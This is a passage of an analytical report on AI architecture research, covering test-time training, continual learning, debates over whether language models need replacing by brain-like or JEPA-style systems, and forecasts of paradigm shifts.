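When HRM answers an ARC-AGI puzzle, it receives only the new grid and an identification number, not the puzzle's worked examples. It must already have learned the rule for that number from the examples during training. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that TRM, which works the same way, scores zero if the number is blank or random. ARC Prize therefore describes HRM as a form of test-time training, in which gradient descent on a task's own examples stores the solution in the weights.

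Test-time training also helps language models. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning* (2024), Ekin Akyürek and colleagues turned each ARC task's few examples into a small training set, trained a copy of an eight-billion-parameter model on it, used that copy to answer the task, and then discarded the changes to its weights. Accuracy rose up to sixfold and reached 53% on the public validation tasks. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) likewise summarises the literature as showing that temporary changes to the weights work better than examples in the context on tasks like these.

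Such methods usually change only a small part of the model. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a weight matrix W stays fixed and training adjusts a correction BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the correction has 131,072 numbers, under 1% of the original 16.8 million. Removing the correction restores the original model exactly.

Arnuv Tandon, Karan Dalal and colleagues (2025) used the same principle for long documents in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*. Their model attends only to a window of recent text. As it reads, it keeps training some of its weights to predict the next token, which stores information from older text in those weights. The developers chose starting weights that would make this training work well. In models with three billion parameters, performance improved with longer texts as much as it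 did with full attention, which wasn't true of Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet. At 128,000 tokens, the model ran 2.7 times as fast as full attention, but it was much worse at retrieving exact details.

Making the changes last is harder. The blogger Sean Goedecke writes that training a model on a company's code does not teach it how the code works, and that the idea has largely fizzled out. Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Self-Adapting Language Models*. A model with seven billion parameters trained on a passage and then answered questions about it without seeing it again:

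| Training material | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% |
| The passage and conclusions that the model drew from it | 39.7% |
| The same, after the model learned to write more useful conclusions | 47.0% |

Training on the passage itself achieved almost nothing. Training on the model's own restatements of the passage and the inferences it drew from it helped more. To improve this material, the model received a reward based on how well it answered questions after training on it. But as it learned one passage after another, its answers about the earlier ones got worse, so the method partly solved the problem of what to learn but did not solve catastrophic forgetting.

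Sakana AI's Doc-to-LoRA (2026) stores a document in a model's weights without taking gradient steps on it. A second network reads the document and produces a LoRA correction that contains it. This is fast, but storing a document is still some way from getting better at a job.

The deployed system closest to continual learning may be Cursor's code-completion model. In 2025 Cursor reported that it trained this model by reinforcement learning on which suggestions users accepted, drawing on more than 400 million requests a day. It could release a new version and collect the data for the next training step within about two hours. One resulting version made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The developer still runs the training and all users share one set of weights, but updates can come about two hours apart instead of several months. If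 that interval became much shorter and each customer had separate weights, the main difference between retraining and continual learning would be who started the process.

### Nested Learning

In *Nested Learning* (2025), Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues tried to build a general theory from such pieces. They describe a model's architecture and its training algorithm, which engineers normally treat as separate, as learning processes at different speeds, one inside another. Reading a text changes the attention memory quickly, and pretraining changes the weights slowly. They propose adding levels that change at speeds in between.

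In their design, a layer contains a series of feed-forward blocks. Block ℓ saves up its errors and changes its weights only once every C_ℓ steps:

θ_ℓ ← θ_ℓ − (accumulated update), if the step number is a multiple of C_ℓ
θ_ℓ stays the same otherwise

If three blocks had intervals of 16, 256 and 4,096, the first would adapt to the current page and the third to the whole book. When a fast block overwrote something, a slower one might still have it and could pass it back. Hinton and Plaut had used the same principle when they gave each connection two weights.

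HOPE combines this system with a memory that learns its own update rule. Behrouz and colleagues call its results in language modelling, continual learning and long texts promising. Their models were small, and nobody outside Google can tell whether the idea has been developed further.

### Byrnes's argument

A language model might not need any of these mechanisms if it could learn how to learn during training, then keep learning in its context window with its weights frozen. It might pick this up from the many records of people getting better at things in its pretraining data and from practising long tasks in post-training, but Byrnes (2026) argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that it can't.

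Byrnes's standard for continual learning is a system such as AlphaZero or the brain, which has a way to choose actions and a rule that permanently changes its weights, and gets more competent the longer it runs. He imagines training a transformer to imitate a program that learns the video game Breakout from nothing over a million rounds, then freezing the transformer's weights. To imitate the program faithfully, the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of a million weight changes using only its temporary activations. Byrnes thinks this is impossible in practice, and that the only way to get the result of a million steps of learning is to carry them out.

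In the comments, Byrnes says that the same argument rules out learning the process through reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. He also imagines a developer who removes all trace of linear algebra from the training data, then gives the finished model several textbooks on the subject in its context. He confidently predicts that the model could not solve hard problems that go beyond the books. A textbook sentence about eigenvectors makes no sense to a reader who doesn't already understand matrices, and a transformer has only its stack of layers in which to build each idea on the one before. If it writes notes, the computation for the next token starts again at the first layer with the same weights, so the notes are as unintelligible as the textbook. A human student becomes able to read the book because her brain changes over the weeks.

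Other commenters under *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* accepted that current models would fail the test but doubted that failure was inevitable. Alex, who gave the most developed reply, argued that a model that writes notes can perform any number of dependent steps, because each token feeds the next. Alex also suggested that the KV cache could serve the same purpose as new weights. If the model wrote a clear explanation of a matrix, the cache entry for the final full stop could hold a compact representation of the idea, which later tokens could look up instead of working it out again.

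Another commenter objected that a cache entry at a given layer contains only the processing of the layers below it, so the first layers of a new computation find almost nothing usable there. The rich entries are in the upper layers, and only upper layers can reach them. Everything else has to pass through the written tokens, and one token from a vocabulary of 160,000 carries at most about 17 bits. Thousands of tokens are still enough for a good textbook, so the dispute depends on whether any text could explain linear algebra to a network of, say, 93 layers that starts from zero every time. Byrnes says that no such text exists. Alex thinks one might exist for a near-future model, and that reinforcement learning might teach the model to write it. Nobody knows how many steps of understanding 93 layers can perform.

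Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, but work on a rare language comes fairly close. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences for Kalamang, which has fewer than 200 speakers, and reported that it translated about as well as a person who had learned from the same material. Seth Aycock and colleagues then tested the parts of the book separately and found that nearly all the benefit came from the example sentences and almost none from the grammatical explanations. This supports Byrnes, because the models matched patterns and didn't absorb the explanations. But the experiment predates today's reasoning models, which could work on a grammar for hours, so it is worth repeating.

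One commenter cited *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents* as a counterexample, because a transformer trained on another program's learning history seemed to learn faster than that program had. Byrnes replied that the transformer had probably seen the program's later, better play. Someone who watches a friend fail twenty times before beating an opponent, and then wins on the second try, has learned how to beat that opponent, not how to learn. The commenter agreed that he had misread the graph, though he still thought that a related system, OmniRL, learned tasks unlike its training data. So far, the evidence that frozen transformers can learn how to learn, in Byrnes's demanding sense, is weak.

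Another reply is that the problem lies in the transformer rather than in imitation. A transformer with D layers can perform only about D steps of gradient descent in one pass, regardless of its context length or training. A model with the right kind of recurrent memory would not have this limit. The recurrent layers in K3 are probably not the right kind. They are practical to train because a computer can combine their updates in advance, but that shortcut doesn't work for a long chain of reasoning, in which each step depends on the result of the last.

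Byrnes acknowledges that his argument applies only to models whose weights are frozen. If software keeps changing a language model's weights as it works, he counts that as real continual learning. The argument therefore doesn't apply to test-time training, at least within one document, or to any system that trains on its own conclusions.

He has a separate, less developed reason to think that such systems will disappoint. He doubts that language models working alone could invent useful new concepts and get them into their own weights. His evidence was the laboratories' spending on training data and the way models get lost in unusual private code. Both observations date from the first half of 2026 and could have other explanations, such as models needing more training. When a commenter cited a successful new mathematics system as evidence against his view, he answered that it relied on Lean,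 a program that checks proofs, while people did mathematics for centuries without one, and he left the question for time to settle.

The published experiments suggest that adding weight changes to a language model is feasible on a small scale, but they don't show that it keeps working for months. The model in *Self-Adapting Language Models* was already forgetting after a series of short passages.

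Alex also questioned how much this matters. He argued that AI research already has well-developed concepts from statistics, computer science and engineering, and that many improvements need no new ones. Models that know these concepts from pretraining might automate the research without learning anything as deep as linear algebra on the job, and then find a better learning algorithm themselves. Byrnes doesn't rule this out in his post, and he says readers should not conclude from it that language models can't scale to superintelligence.

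## Why do laboratories add to transformers more often than they replace them?

Instead of letting a released model change its own weights, a laboratory can always spend the money on training another model whose weights stay fixed. A commenter on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten described a commercial problem with models that learn after release. The leading companies release a new model every few months, so a customer whose copy had learned on the job would have to start over at each upgrade. The customer would also need its own version of the weights. If the copy takes two months to become noticeably better and a stronger model arrives after three, the customer benefits for one month. Other alternatives to the standard way of building language models face similar obstacles.

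### One change at a time

A laboratory with a working model can change one part, retrain it and compare the scores. A replacement changes many parts at once, so a low score could mean that the idea is bad, the learning rate was wrong or the code has a bug.

If a new design has ten novel parts, each with an 80% chance of working, an engineer who tests them separately in an existing model will keep eight on average. If the design needs all ten to work, and they succeed or fail independently, it has about an 11% chance of working (0.8¹⁰). Byrnes's brain-like system is closer to the second case because its parts depend on one another.

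Researchers who want an alternative to language models also work by single changes once they have something to change. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, developed a model at Meta that learns from video. They started from an earlier version and measured average accuracy on six classification tasks:

| Change | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| 22 million training videos instead of 2 million | 1.0 |
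| 1 billion parameters instead of 300 million | 1.5 |
| 252,000 training steps instead of 90,000 | 0.8 |
| Sharper and longer clips | 0.7 |

Together, these changes took the model from 84.2% to 88.2%. None of them is a new idea, and each needed a baseline to improve on. A new architecture has to compete with a transformer that has had nine years of such gains.

Thinking Machines Lab, which the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati founded in February 2025, had no older models to protect and raised $2 billion within months. It still chose a mixture-of-experts design for Inkling 2 Small, which it announced in November 2026. According to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*, the company credits its progress to "improvements made at every step of our training process". Although the company was new, its engineers inherited the industry's software,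 chips and know-how, which may matter more than a firm's attachment to its own products.

### Chips, weights and data

The time a training run takes depends on the number of operations and on how much of the chips' capacity the software can use. If transformer code keeps the chips 50% busy and code for a new design manages 10%, the new design must learn five times as much from each operation to match the transformer in the same training time. Olmo Hybrid lost part of its advantage this way, and a similar problem contributed to MiniMax's return to full attention. Engineers can close the gap, but few will spend months doing so for an unproven design.

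Trained weights are an even larger asset. DeepSeek needed only a little further training to add sparse attention to a finished model, whereas Solar Open 2's developers had to train nearly all of its weights from scratch to add recurrent layers. A system that learns in a completely different way presumably couldn't reuse any weights, though it could still train on text the old model wrote.

Language models also have an advantage in data, because people had already put an enormous amount of text online. World models, which predict how an environment will change, need video, ideally of ordinary tasks from the point of view of the person doing them. The publication Transformer reports that start-ups pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, described today's general-purpose world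 models as "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion in its successor, GPT-3.

Benchmarks also favor transformers, since most of them measure what a model can do at release. Byrnes expects a new kind of AI to get little attention or money until it does something that language models can't, and language models can already do a great deal.

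### While scaling still pays

Laboratories also have less reason to replace the existing recipe while it is still improving. There is little hard evidence that it will stop improving soon, according to Transformer, and most leading researchers expect more data and compute to keep producing stronger models for now.

Suppose a billion dollars of ordinary training will almost certainly produce a useful improvement, while the same billion spent on a new design has one chance in twenty of producing an improvement ten times as large. The expected gain from the new design is about half that from ordinary training. A sensible company would first try the new design at a hundredth of the cost, but that trial could miss an algorithm whose advantage, like the transformer's over the LSTM, grows with the training budget.

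Companies do look for alternatives to transformers. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said there was a roughly 50% chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that the age of scaling is over and that AI is back in an age of research, "just with big computers". Companies therefore prefer adding to transformers much more strongly in their largest training runs than in their research departments.

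### New paradigms and old ones

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander responds to the argument that AGI must be far away because language models can never become AGI and a new paradigm is needed. He accepts both premises for the sake of argument but denies that the conclusion follows.

He asks how new the paradigm has to be, and compares the history of AI to an evolutionary tree. Today's chatbots share a recent ancestor with each other and a much older one with everything else that descends from the multi-layer networks of the 1960s. He argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning too. Sceptics such as Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, usually think the field took a wrong turn in 2017, with transformers and language models.

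To estimate when something as important as the transformer might come next, Alexander uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a thing will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. His numbers follow from one assumption, that we are looking at the paradigm at a random moment in its life. Let T be its total lifetime in years. It is nine years old now, so the fraction of its life that has passed is 9/T, and by assumption this fraction is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The paradigm survives more than t further years if T is greater than 9 + t, which is the same as saying that the fraction is below 9/(9 + t). Hence

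P(survives t more years) = 9/(9 + t)

This falls to one half when t = 9, so the median is nine more years. It falls to three quarters when t = 3, so there is a 25% chance that the end comes within three. For a paradigm of age a, the two figures are a and a/3, and the choice of ancestor decides the answer:

| What has to change | Start, as Alexander dates it | Age | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
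|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning at length before answering | 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years |
| Training chatbots on human feedback | 2022 | 4 | 16 months | 4 years |
| Transformers and language models | 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning | 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years |
| Multi-layer networks | 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years |

Alexander concludes from the third and fourth rows that even someone who thinks AGI needs a shift as large as deep learning should allow a 25% chance of it within about five years. That is roughly when people who think language models alone will lead to AGI expect it to arrive.

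The rule is crude, and its record on this subject is mixed. In 2018, when the transformer was a year old, the rule implied a one-in-nine chance that the design would last until 2026, as it has. In 2015, when the LSTM was 18 years old, the rule implied an 18% chance that it would lose its place by 2019, which it largely did. Both outcomes were unlikely under the rule, but not unlikely enough to refute it.

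A more serious problem is that the next paradigm may not be the one AGI needs. The calculation estimates when something as important as the transformer will arrive, but that invention could be very useful and also fall short of AGI. If there is an even chance that the next paradigm is the right one, the 25% chance of a new paradigm within three years becomes a 12.5% chance of the one AGI needs. It also matters whether AGI needs one new idea or two, the range Hassabis gives, because two shifts in a row take longer than one.

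Alexander considers two reasons why his estimate might be too early. First, the easy discoveries may already have been made, but he replies that the number of researchers has grown fast enough to compensate and that AI will soon contribute. Second, a new paradigm might need years to mature, as the transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but he replies that most of those years went into scaling up and that the data centres now exist. The second reply works for an algorithm that needs only chips, but less well for world models, whose developers still have to collect the video.

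He also makes an argument that doesn't depend on Lindy's law. New paradigms have been useful in the past because they let scaling continue after the old method stopped turning compute into results efficiently. Language models still turn compute into results efficiently, so laboratories won't risk much on alternatives. If scaling stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while laboratories try the proposals they already have, before progress resumes from where it stopped.

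The two arguments are hard to reconcile. In the Lindy calculation, the chance of a shift depends only on the paradigm's age and starts at about 11% a year. In the second argument, it depends on whether scaling still works, so it should be well below 11% while language models improve and far above it once they stall. Anyone who believes the second argument would need to forecast when scaling will stall, which is much harder than the Lindy calculation.

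The change from recurrence to attention doesn't quite match the second argument either. Recurrent translation systems were still improving in 2017, and Google's team looked for an alternative because recurrence used their GPUs inefficiently. The LSTM did turn out to be poor at converting compute into accuracy, but that became obvious only once there was something better to compare it with. Today's language models could be inefficient in the same way without anyone knowing.

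Progress also sped up, since the transformer improved faster with compute than the LSTM had. Extrapolating language model progress through a change of paradigm, as Alexander recommends, could therefore underestimate later progress. It could also overestimate it if the existing proposals all turn out to be bad.

### What the record leaves out

Transformers seem to absorb every new idea partly because of where people look. A list of the ideas inside today's language models will contain only additions, because an idea that had replaced language models wouldn't be inside one. Counting from 2017 also turns up no replacements, because the last one was the transformer itself, introduced that year.

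Few failed replacements are reported, also. A company that spends six months on a new architecture and gives up has little reason to publish, and a reviewer has little reason to accept a paper about a design that failed. Unsuccessful additions go unreported for the same reasons, but Narang's team and Zhao's team later tested dozens of them. Nobody seems to have done the same for complete replacements, probably because testing each one would take a whole research programme.

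Laboratories could have kept more additions than replacements simply because researchers tried more additions. In the Tencent experiments, two of 19 modifications passed the strictest test, or about one in ten. Suppose that replacements succeed just as often, and that since 2017 researchers have seriously tried 200 modifications and ten replacements. About 20 modifications would have lasted, and there would be a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that all ten replacements failed. These counts are invented, but they show why many successful additions and no successful replacements would be only weak evidence that replacements are worse ideas.

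Replacement is also hard to notice because people extend the word "transformer" to cover the result of each successful change. Some writers still use it for Kimi K3, for instance. If engineers replaced every part, one at a time, over fifteen years, nobody would announce at any point that the transformer had been replaced.

Start-ups raising money, by contrast, have an incentive to present a modest variation as a new paradigm. Alexandre LeBrun, who runs the world-model company AMI Labs, told TechCrunch that "in six months, every company will call itself a world model to raise funding."

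### One gaming GPU

Byrnes thinks the incumbents' advantages may not matter. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that an AI with human-level ability and speed would need something like one consumer gaming GPU, even to train from scratch. Once people knew the algorithm, tens of thousands of groups could build superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at essentially everything. He thinks the work leading to superintelligence mostly consists of researchers publishing papers and code about toy models. If so, a company with five data centres and a superb transformer codebase could not stop that work.

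He also expects training from random weights to adult ability to take a couple of weeks, about 500 times faster than the 20 years or so a person needs. If one GPU runs the algorithm at human speed, that would take about 500 GPUs, or 175,000 GPU-hours. At the two dollars an hour that DeepSeek assumed for R1, the training would cost $350,000. This is more than a hobbyist would spend, but thousands of companies and university departments could afford it.

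Byrnes also expects the work to take little labour. He estimates 0–30 person-years of research between the new AI first doing something clearly relevant to AGI and the arrival of superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a scenario that starts from language models, puts the same step at millions of person-years. Byrnes attributes the difference to imitation. Language models get impressive quickly by copying human text, then struggle to go beyond what people know. A system like AlphaZero learns from scratch, so most of the work goes into reaching the level of a skilled human, and passing it takes little more. For progress to be slow after the new AI becomes impressive, he says, there would have to be an obstacle that takes hundreds of person-years of research to overcome but doesn't stop the AI from becoming impressive in the first place, and he can't think of one.

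Real experience is one candidate. AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself, but an AI learning to run a company may have to wait months to find out whether a decision was good, and running 500 copies would not shorten the wait. Byrnes would presumably say that people learn to run companies from quite limited experience. That is true, but they also have colleagues and books.

The 30 person-years also start only once an algorithm is relevant, and Byrnes says that getting it to that point takes a lot of work. The incumbents' advantages could delay that stage by drawing away talent and funding. Neuroscientists and AI researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out what the cortex computes. Byrnes gives "probably 5–25 years" until AGI and adds "who knows really".

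An economist would object that if such a valuable algorithm existed, someone would have found it. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs that people could have made many years earlier are rare in profitable technologies, though he lists a few, including wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin. Mathematicians have been offered a million dollars to prove the Riemann hypothesis for a quarter of a century, and the proof may still turn out to be short. Byrnes's main evidence that there is an algorithm to find is the cortex, which works although nobody has written down how. Whether the algorithm would run on a gaming GPU is less certain, because his estimate rests, as he says, on many opinions about what the brain computes.

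The transformer's origin gives him some support. The small transformer, trained on only eight GPUs, beat the best German translation systems, so researchers can demonstrate a replacement on modest equipment. But the people who built it worked at Google, which also owned one of the systems they beat.

### LeCun's bet

Some researchers with large budgets are now trying to replace language models, including David Silver at Ineffable Intelligence and Yann LeCun at AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence) Labs. AMI Labs was less than three months old when it raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Investors valued it at $3.5 billion before the investment. One of them, Nvidia, profits whether or not transformers are replaced, because the alternative also needs GPUs.

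LeCun told an audience at Sciences Po in September 2026 that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”*, 2026). AMI Labs' *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026) accepts that predicting the next piece of data has worked astonishingly well for language, but argues that it works badly for data from cameras and other sensors, because much of what they record is unpredictable.

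A model that had to predict every pixel of a field would need to guess where each blade of grass will be. LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a summary of the scene, and can leave the grass out. Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 in these steps:

1. The software cuts a video into small blocks and hides some of them.
2. An encoder network E turns the visible blocks x into vectors.
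3. A predictor network P receives these vectors and the positions of the hidden blocks, and guesses the vectors that belong there.
4. A second copy of the encoder, Ē, processes the complete video y and supplies the correct vectors.
5. Gradient descent changes E and P to reduce the difference, | P(E(x), positions) − Ē(y) |.

If the encoder gave every block the same vector, the predictor would always be right, but the system would have learned nothing. To prevent this, the training software sets Ē's weights to a slowly moving average of E's past weights and never adjusts them to make the targets easier to predict. Changes to E therefore affect the targets only gradually.

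The resulting network can describe video but can't act. To let it control a robot arm, the team froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. This predictor takes the current description of the scene and a possible movement, and predicts the next description. To pick up a cup, the software encodes a picture of the goal and searches for movements whose predicted outcome is closest to it. The robot then moves a little and the software plans again, without using any reward.

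TuttoTech's *Meta, l'IA che prevede il mondo* (2026) reports that Meta's model succeeded 65–80% of the time at picking up and placing unfamiliar objects in two laboratories it hadn't seen. The rooms were controlled, and the model had already trained on video of other robots. That training used only 62 hours of video, though, and the model probably learned most from the million hours of ordinary video.

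V-JEPA 2's encoder and predictor are both vision transformers, which treat blocks of an image or video as tokens, and the robot's predictor is another transformer with 300 million parameters. The system differs from a language model in its training objective and the origin of its goals. By this report's definitions, such a system would replace the language-model recipe while keeping the network. Kimi did the reverse, changing most of the attention layers and keeping the recipe. It is uncertain whether AMI's own systems will look like V-JEPA 2. AMI co-founder Michael Rabbat, who also worked on V-JEPA 2, said the company was still researching and building, and gave no plan or timetable for products, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz.

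Researchers have already added JEPA to language models, too. Assran and colleagues connected their JEPA video encoder to a language model and reported the best results among models of about eight billion parameters on several video question-answering tests. *VL-JEPA* (2025) instead makes text generation a component of a JEPA, which predicts the meaning of a text as a vector and uses a decoder when somebody needs actual words.

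LeCun's argument also depends on how much of the world a language model can work out for itself, and the evidence is mixed. "Transformer" describes a 2022 experiment in which a small GPT, trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, developed internal activity that represented the board. In a later experiment, transformers learned to give almost perfect driving directions for New York, but the map they seemed to have formed contained impossible routes.

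JEPA's developers know it is still far from AGI. It can plan only over short periods because prediction errors accumulate. In October 2026 Rabbat, LeCun and three colleagues proposed H-JEPA, which stacks several predictors. The top one predicts furthest ahead, and its predictions become intermediate goals for the one below, so a robot could aim for "arm above the cup" before working out the individual movements. According to NYU Center for Data Science's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026), another group that includes LeCun has built a world model that adjusts itself while it plans, for instance when an object is lighter than expected. Released language models can't change after deployment, so this may be the part of the programme most worth following.

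### Shazeer's new job

*Transformer* also reported that OpenAI had hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the original transformer paper, to study new architectures, and suggested that the transformer's position was less secure if even he was looking beyond it. The Straits Times' *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to leave for rival ChatGPT’s OpenAI* confirms that Shazeer, who co-led the development of Google's Gemini models, announced the move on June 17, 2026.

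OpenAI evidently thinks architecture is worth a famous researcher's time, but Shazeer's appointment is weak evidence of whether it expects to add to the transformer or replace it. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that Shazeer would lead its research on AI architecture, according to Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator*. That research could include anything from a new activation function to a new kind of network. Long Yue (2026), on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, relays reports that Shazeer has two tasks, exploring new architectures and continuing to develop the existing transformer. Shazeer has done both kinds of work before, on the original transformer and on mixture-of-experts.

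### Would AI researchers try more replacements?

If AI systems take over much of AI research, trying a replacement should become easier. The people building the strongest language models would then also have the best tools for replacing them. Adam Marblestone, who runs the research non-profit Convergent Research, told Transformer that a scaled-up model "might invent a way to solve continual learning, because it's a researcher". He doubts this will happen soon, because he thinks language models will find it hard to move beyond their own paradigm. Byrnes is more doubtful, and expects language models to remain useful tools, like programming libraries and search engines.

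AI could narrow the cost gap between adding to transformers and replacing them, depending on how much of each cost is labour. Suppose that testing an addition costs $0.2 million in labour and $0.8 million in computing, while testing a replacement costs $9 million in labour, mostly for new software, and $3 million in computing. The replacement is then 12 times as expensive. If AI makes labour ten times cheaper, the addition costs $0.82 million and the replacement $3.9 million, which is less than five times as much. Moonshot used an early K3 to optimise GPU code, which suggests that such savings are plausible in software.

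The gap closes much less when computing dominates the cost. If a new algorithm shows its advantage only in a run that costs $100 million, free labour hardly changes the decision, and AI researchers will compete with ordinary training for the same chips. Like human researchers, they may also favour additions because a small gain over a known baseline is easy to score. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) requires that scoring to be automatic. A design that does worse than the transformer this year but might do better at a hundred times the size would score poorly, unless someone found a way to reward long-term potential.

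## Is "brain-like or language-model AGI" a false choice?

The argument for a hybrid is that developers usually add useful ideas to the language-model recipe and keep most of the recipe, as they did with mixture-of-experts, sparse attention and training on checkable answers. Researchers had also improved recurrent networks by adding attention, then deeper stacks, then mixture-of-experts, but in 2017 the transformer removed the recurrence. A forecaster earlier that year could reasonably have expected another addition instead. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that replacing recurrence was worth more than all the additions they measured.

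New ideas in AI do tend to be absorbed into transformer language models, but the most important idea could still be an exception. The argument next assumes that a principle taken from the brain would be absorbed like the others, and most of the disagreement is about that assumption.

### The cortex as proof

Byrnes thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack, and in *Foom & Doom 1* he offers the human brain as proof that it exists. His reasoning runs roughly like this:

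1. The cortex is more or less one learning algorithm. It has about 100 million similar units, each with six or so layers, and it starts out with random settings.
2. That one design, without modification, invented farming, science, computers and rockets. None of these has any straightforward connection to life on the African savannah.
3. The design has to fit in the genome. People have about 25,000 genes, which also have to specify hair follicles and everything else in the body, and not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees.
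4. Nobody knows how the cortex works. Dozens of theories explain what its layers do, and they all disagree. If one of them were correct and complete, a programmer could turn it into a simulation that sees, talks and founds companies. The existing simulations are toys.

He concludes that there is a very different kind of learning algorithm that no one has yet discovered. He adds that anyone who doubts the claim about the cortex can apply the same argument to the whole brain.

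The first three steps are good evidence that a general learner is possible and has a fairly short description, but weaker evidence that it will be easy to find. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied in the comments that much of a modern language model also has a simple core, which would fit in a 30-page guide but still took many years of research to develop.

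The weakest step in the argument is from "nobody knows how it works" to "very different". An algorithm that nobody has identified could turn out to resemble one we already have. Another commenter quoted the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who wrote that machine-learning models "have basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The commenter added that brains cannot run the standard training algorithm of artificial networks in its usual form, so people might fail to recognise a familiar method in the cortex. He also said that several alternatives to the transformer, including Mamba, match it without substantially beating it, which suggests that most of the gains come from scale. Someone replied that these models could equally share a limit because the whole approach is flawed, which is close to Byrnes's own view. The claim that the alternatives only match the transformer is also a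 little out of date, since Olmo Hybrid later learned more from each training token than a transformer did.

Byrnes cites how people learn as evidence that the two algorithms differ. Children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as deaf children did with Nicaraguan Sign Language. A language model trained from random weights on data without grammatical language would not start producing it.

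A commenter objected that something like this had already happened. In 2017 Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel trained groups of small networks from scratch in a shared simulated world, and the networks came to use symbols with interpretable meanings. This is a fair counterexample to the idea that artificial networks can't invent a language. But the networks were learning to achieve goals together, and nobody gave them sentences to imitate. The experiment therefore supports Byrnes's point that what a network can invent depends a great deal on its training objective, though it also suggests that an ordinary neural network may be enough if the objective is right.

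### Four objections

Byrnes expects four objections to his view. One is that someone would have found such an algorithm by now. He answers with the slow discoveries described in the last section and with causal inference, where confusion lasted for decades until Judea Pearl and others worked out a simple, elegant framework.

Others say that language models will reach superintelligence before any rival gets started. Byrnes believes they never will, even with video and images, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, or software built around the model. He says that he won't argue for this belief in that essay, that he could be wrong, and that he doesn't want to discourage anyone from planning for superintelligent language models. A great deal depends on this belief, but his most careful published argument for it, the one about continual learning, covers only models with frozen weights.

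The objection closest to "false choice" is that a new paradigm would be just a different kind of machine learning. Byrnes thinks "just" understates the change. He expects a shock because the new paradigm would produce far more capable AI with far less compute, and because it would be far harder to make that AI's aims safe.

The LSTM and the transformer are both neural networks that learn by gradient descent, and people who had built one could build the other within months, on the same chips. Yet judging by the curves in the second section, the LSTM would need hundreds of times as much compute to match a transformer at large budgets. People who say "just another flavour" are probably right that the engineers and data centres would carry over, but they have much less reason to assume that the performance or behaviour would.

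The last objection is that language-model agents, rather than people, will discover the new paradigm. Byrnes doubts this. He also says he isn't sure he cares if he's wrong, because he wants to know what happens after the new algorithm exists, whoever finds it.

### Which half of the brain is missing?

Several people who commented on the essay expected parts of the brain's method to end up inside language models. One of them, who had worked on models of the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex, thought that the cortex does roughly the same type of thing as a transformer, in that both build a large predictive model of the world. In this commenter's view, language models lack any equivalent of the areas below the cortex, and AGI will probably be "some extra stuff stapled to an LLM".

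Byrnes had answered this kind of proposal elsewhere in the comments. He thinks the cortex is the "secret sauce". In his view, the brain's other components are either irrelevant to language models or already familiar to their developers, who use negative feedback, temporal difference learning and self-supervised learning wherever these help.

The second step depends on whether the transformer already does most of what the cortex does. If it does, the missing parts are comparatively small and do a different job, and a developer has a good chance of adding them. If the missing part is the cortex's algorithm, it does the job that pretraining on text does now. In machine translation and speech recognition, having two parts with the same job led to replacement.

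The sixth section's comparison of Byrnes's list of brain-like ingredients with today's language models fits both readings. Developers have added most of the ingredients without much trouble, so brain-like ideas can be additions to language models. But adding them has not produced AGI, so either the decisive ingredient is still missing or the existing ones aren't yet good enough or well enough connected.

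Another commenter gave a general reason to expect the parts to be separable. Evolution makes only small local changes, and each has to be useful at the time to spread. The brain's algorithm should therefore consist of many innovations, each of which helped on its own. If the genome has room for, say, 20 of them, researchers might find a few, get something fairly impressive, and then have to work hard for the rest.

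Someone else replied by comparing the brain to a steam engine. Engineers developed the steam engine step by step from cruder machines, but a person who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. Similarly, each of evolution's innovations was useful when it arose because of what was already there, and a laboratory that adds one to a transformer is building on something evolution never had to work with. This reply seems right to me, but it shows only that the parts might be useless separately. Laboratories have to try them to find out whether they are.

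### Mixing in imitation

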